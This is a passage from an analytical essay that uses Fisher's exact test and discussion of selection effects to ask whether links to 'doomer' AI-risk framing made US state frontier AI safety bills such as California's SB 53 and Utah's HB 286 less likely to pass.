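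Fisher's exact test measures how easily chance could produce this result. It keeps the totals fixed at five linked bills and eight failures, and assumes that the link was unrelated to failure. Each of the 495 ways to choose eight bills from twelve is then equally likely to be the set that failed. In the actual result, two of the five linked bills failed, which can happen in 10 ways, and six of the seven unlinked bills failed, which can happen in 7 ways. Together, these give 10 × 7 = 70 ways, or 14.1 per cent of the total. The same calculation gives the probabilities of the other possible splits.

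| Linked bills among the eight failures | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 2 (the actual result) | 70 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 210 | 42.4% |
| 4 | 175 | 35.4% |
| 5 | 35 | 7.1% |

The usual version of the test adds up every split that is no more likely than the actual one, in either direction. Those splits, with one, two and five linked failures, account for 110 of the 495 possible arrangements, or 22 per cent. By convention, researchers start to doubt that luck explains a result when this figure falls below 5 per cent.

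With these totals, the test could never have supported the outcome claim. In the worst possible record for bills with doomer backers, all five linked bills would have failed, along with only three of the seven unlinked ones. A result that extreme in that direction would still occur by chance 7.1 per cent of the time.

The answer also depends heavily on judgment calls about which bills to include and which to count as successes. Colorado's governor signed SB 205, and counting it as a success raises the figure from 22 to 56 per cent. If SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead count as failures because they became law in weakened form, four of five linked bills and six of seven unlinked ones failed. Those rates are as close to equal as the totals allow, and the figure is 100 per cent. Adding Connecticut's SB 5 and California's AB 1405, which governors also signed, and treating both as unlinked gives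 58 per cent.

Fisher's test also assumes that the bills' outcomes were independent. They clearly weren't, so these twelve bills provide less information than twelve unrelated ones would. Six of them are from California, and Newsom decided five of those. Senator Wiener wrote SB 53 because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and the bills in Connecticut and Virginia resembled Colorado's.

There may never be enough bills for a reliable comparison. If linked bills failed 60 per cent of the time and unlinked ones 40 per cent, a study would need about 95 bills of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. States have debated far fewer than 95 serious frontier bills.

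### Bills that sponsors softened in advance

Legislators choose which bills to introduce, and comparing more bills would not correct for that. A sponsor who expects opposition can write a milder bill from the start, and the opposition then never shows up in votes or vetoes.

Suppose a strict safety bill would normally have a 60 per cent chance of becoming law, and doomer framing cuts that to 30 per cent. Sponsors who expect this introduce a mild bill instead, which has a 60 per cent chance even with that framing. Bills linked to doomer framing would then pass as often as other bills. A comparison of outcomes would show no effect, even though the framing had stopped sponsors from introducing any strict bills.

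Something like this may have happened with SB 53, which had no safety duties when Wiener introduced it. That might be why three of the five linked bills became law. But a sponsor who thought the companies' lawyers and lobbyists were too strong would have cut the bill back in the same way, so its mildness doesn't show what Wiener feared.

The choice of bills also distorts the comparison. By CCIA's count, states enacted only about 12 per cent of the AI bills introduced in 2025, whereas nine of the twelve bills here reached a governor. These bills are in the table because they drew public fights and press coverage, and bills that a committee chair quietly shelved are mostly absent. If doomer framing hurts bills early, by persuading a chair not to schedule a hearing, a sample of famous bills would mostly miss the effect. The problem is more severe for Jacobson and colleagues, who studied only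 bills that became law. They acknowledge that they could not observe cases where a partisan trigger had prevented a law from passing.

The parts of a bill that a sponsor softens are a better clue to the sponsor's concerns than the fact that the bill was softened. A sponsor worried about compliance costs would narrow the duties, raise the thresholds and lower the fines, while one worried mainly about the doomer label would keep the duties and change the presentation. Jacobson and colleagues call one way of changing the presentation "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue to whichever established policy area gives it the best chance.

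SB 53's supporters changed both the duties and the presentation. Utah's HB 286 is a clearer example of changed presentation, because Representative Fiefia kept most of SB 53's duties and added a child protection plan. He may have added the plan because he cared about children's safety, as his separate chatbot bill suggests, or because he and his backers judged that arguments about catastrophe would not be enough to persuade a Republican legislature. Their drafts and emails from late 2025 would show which reason applied.
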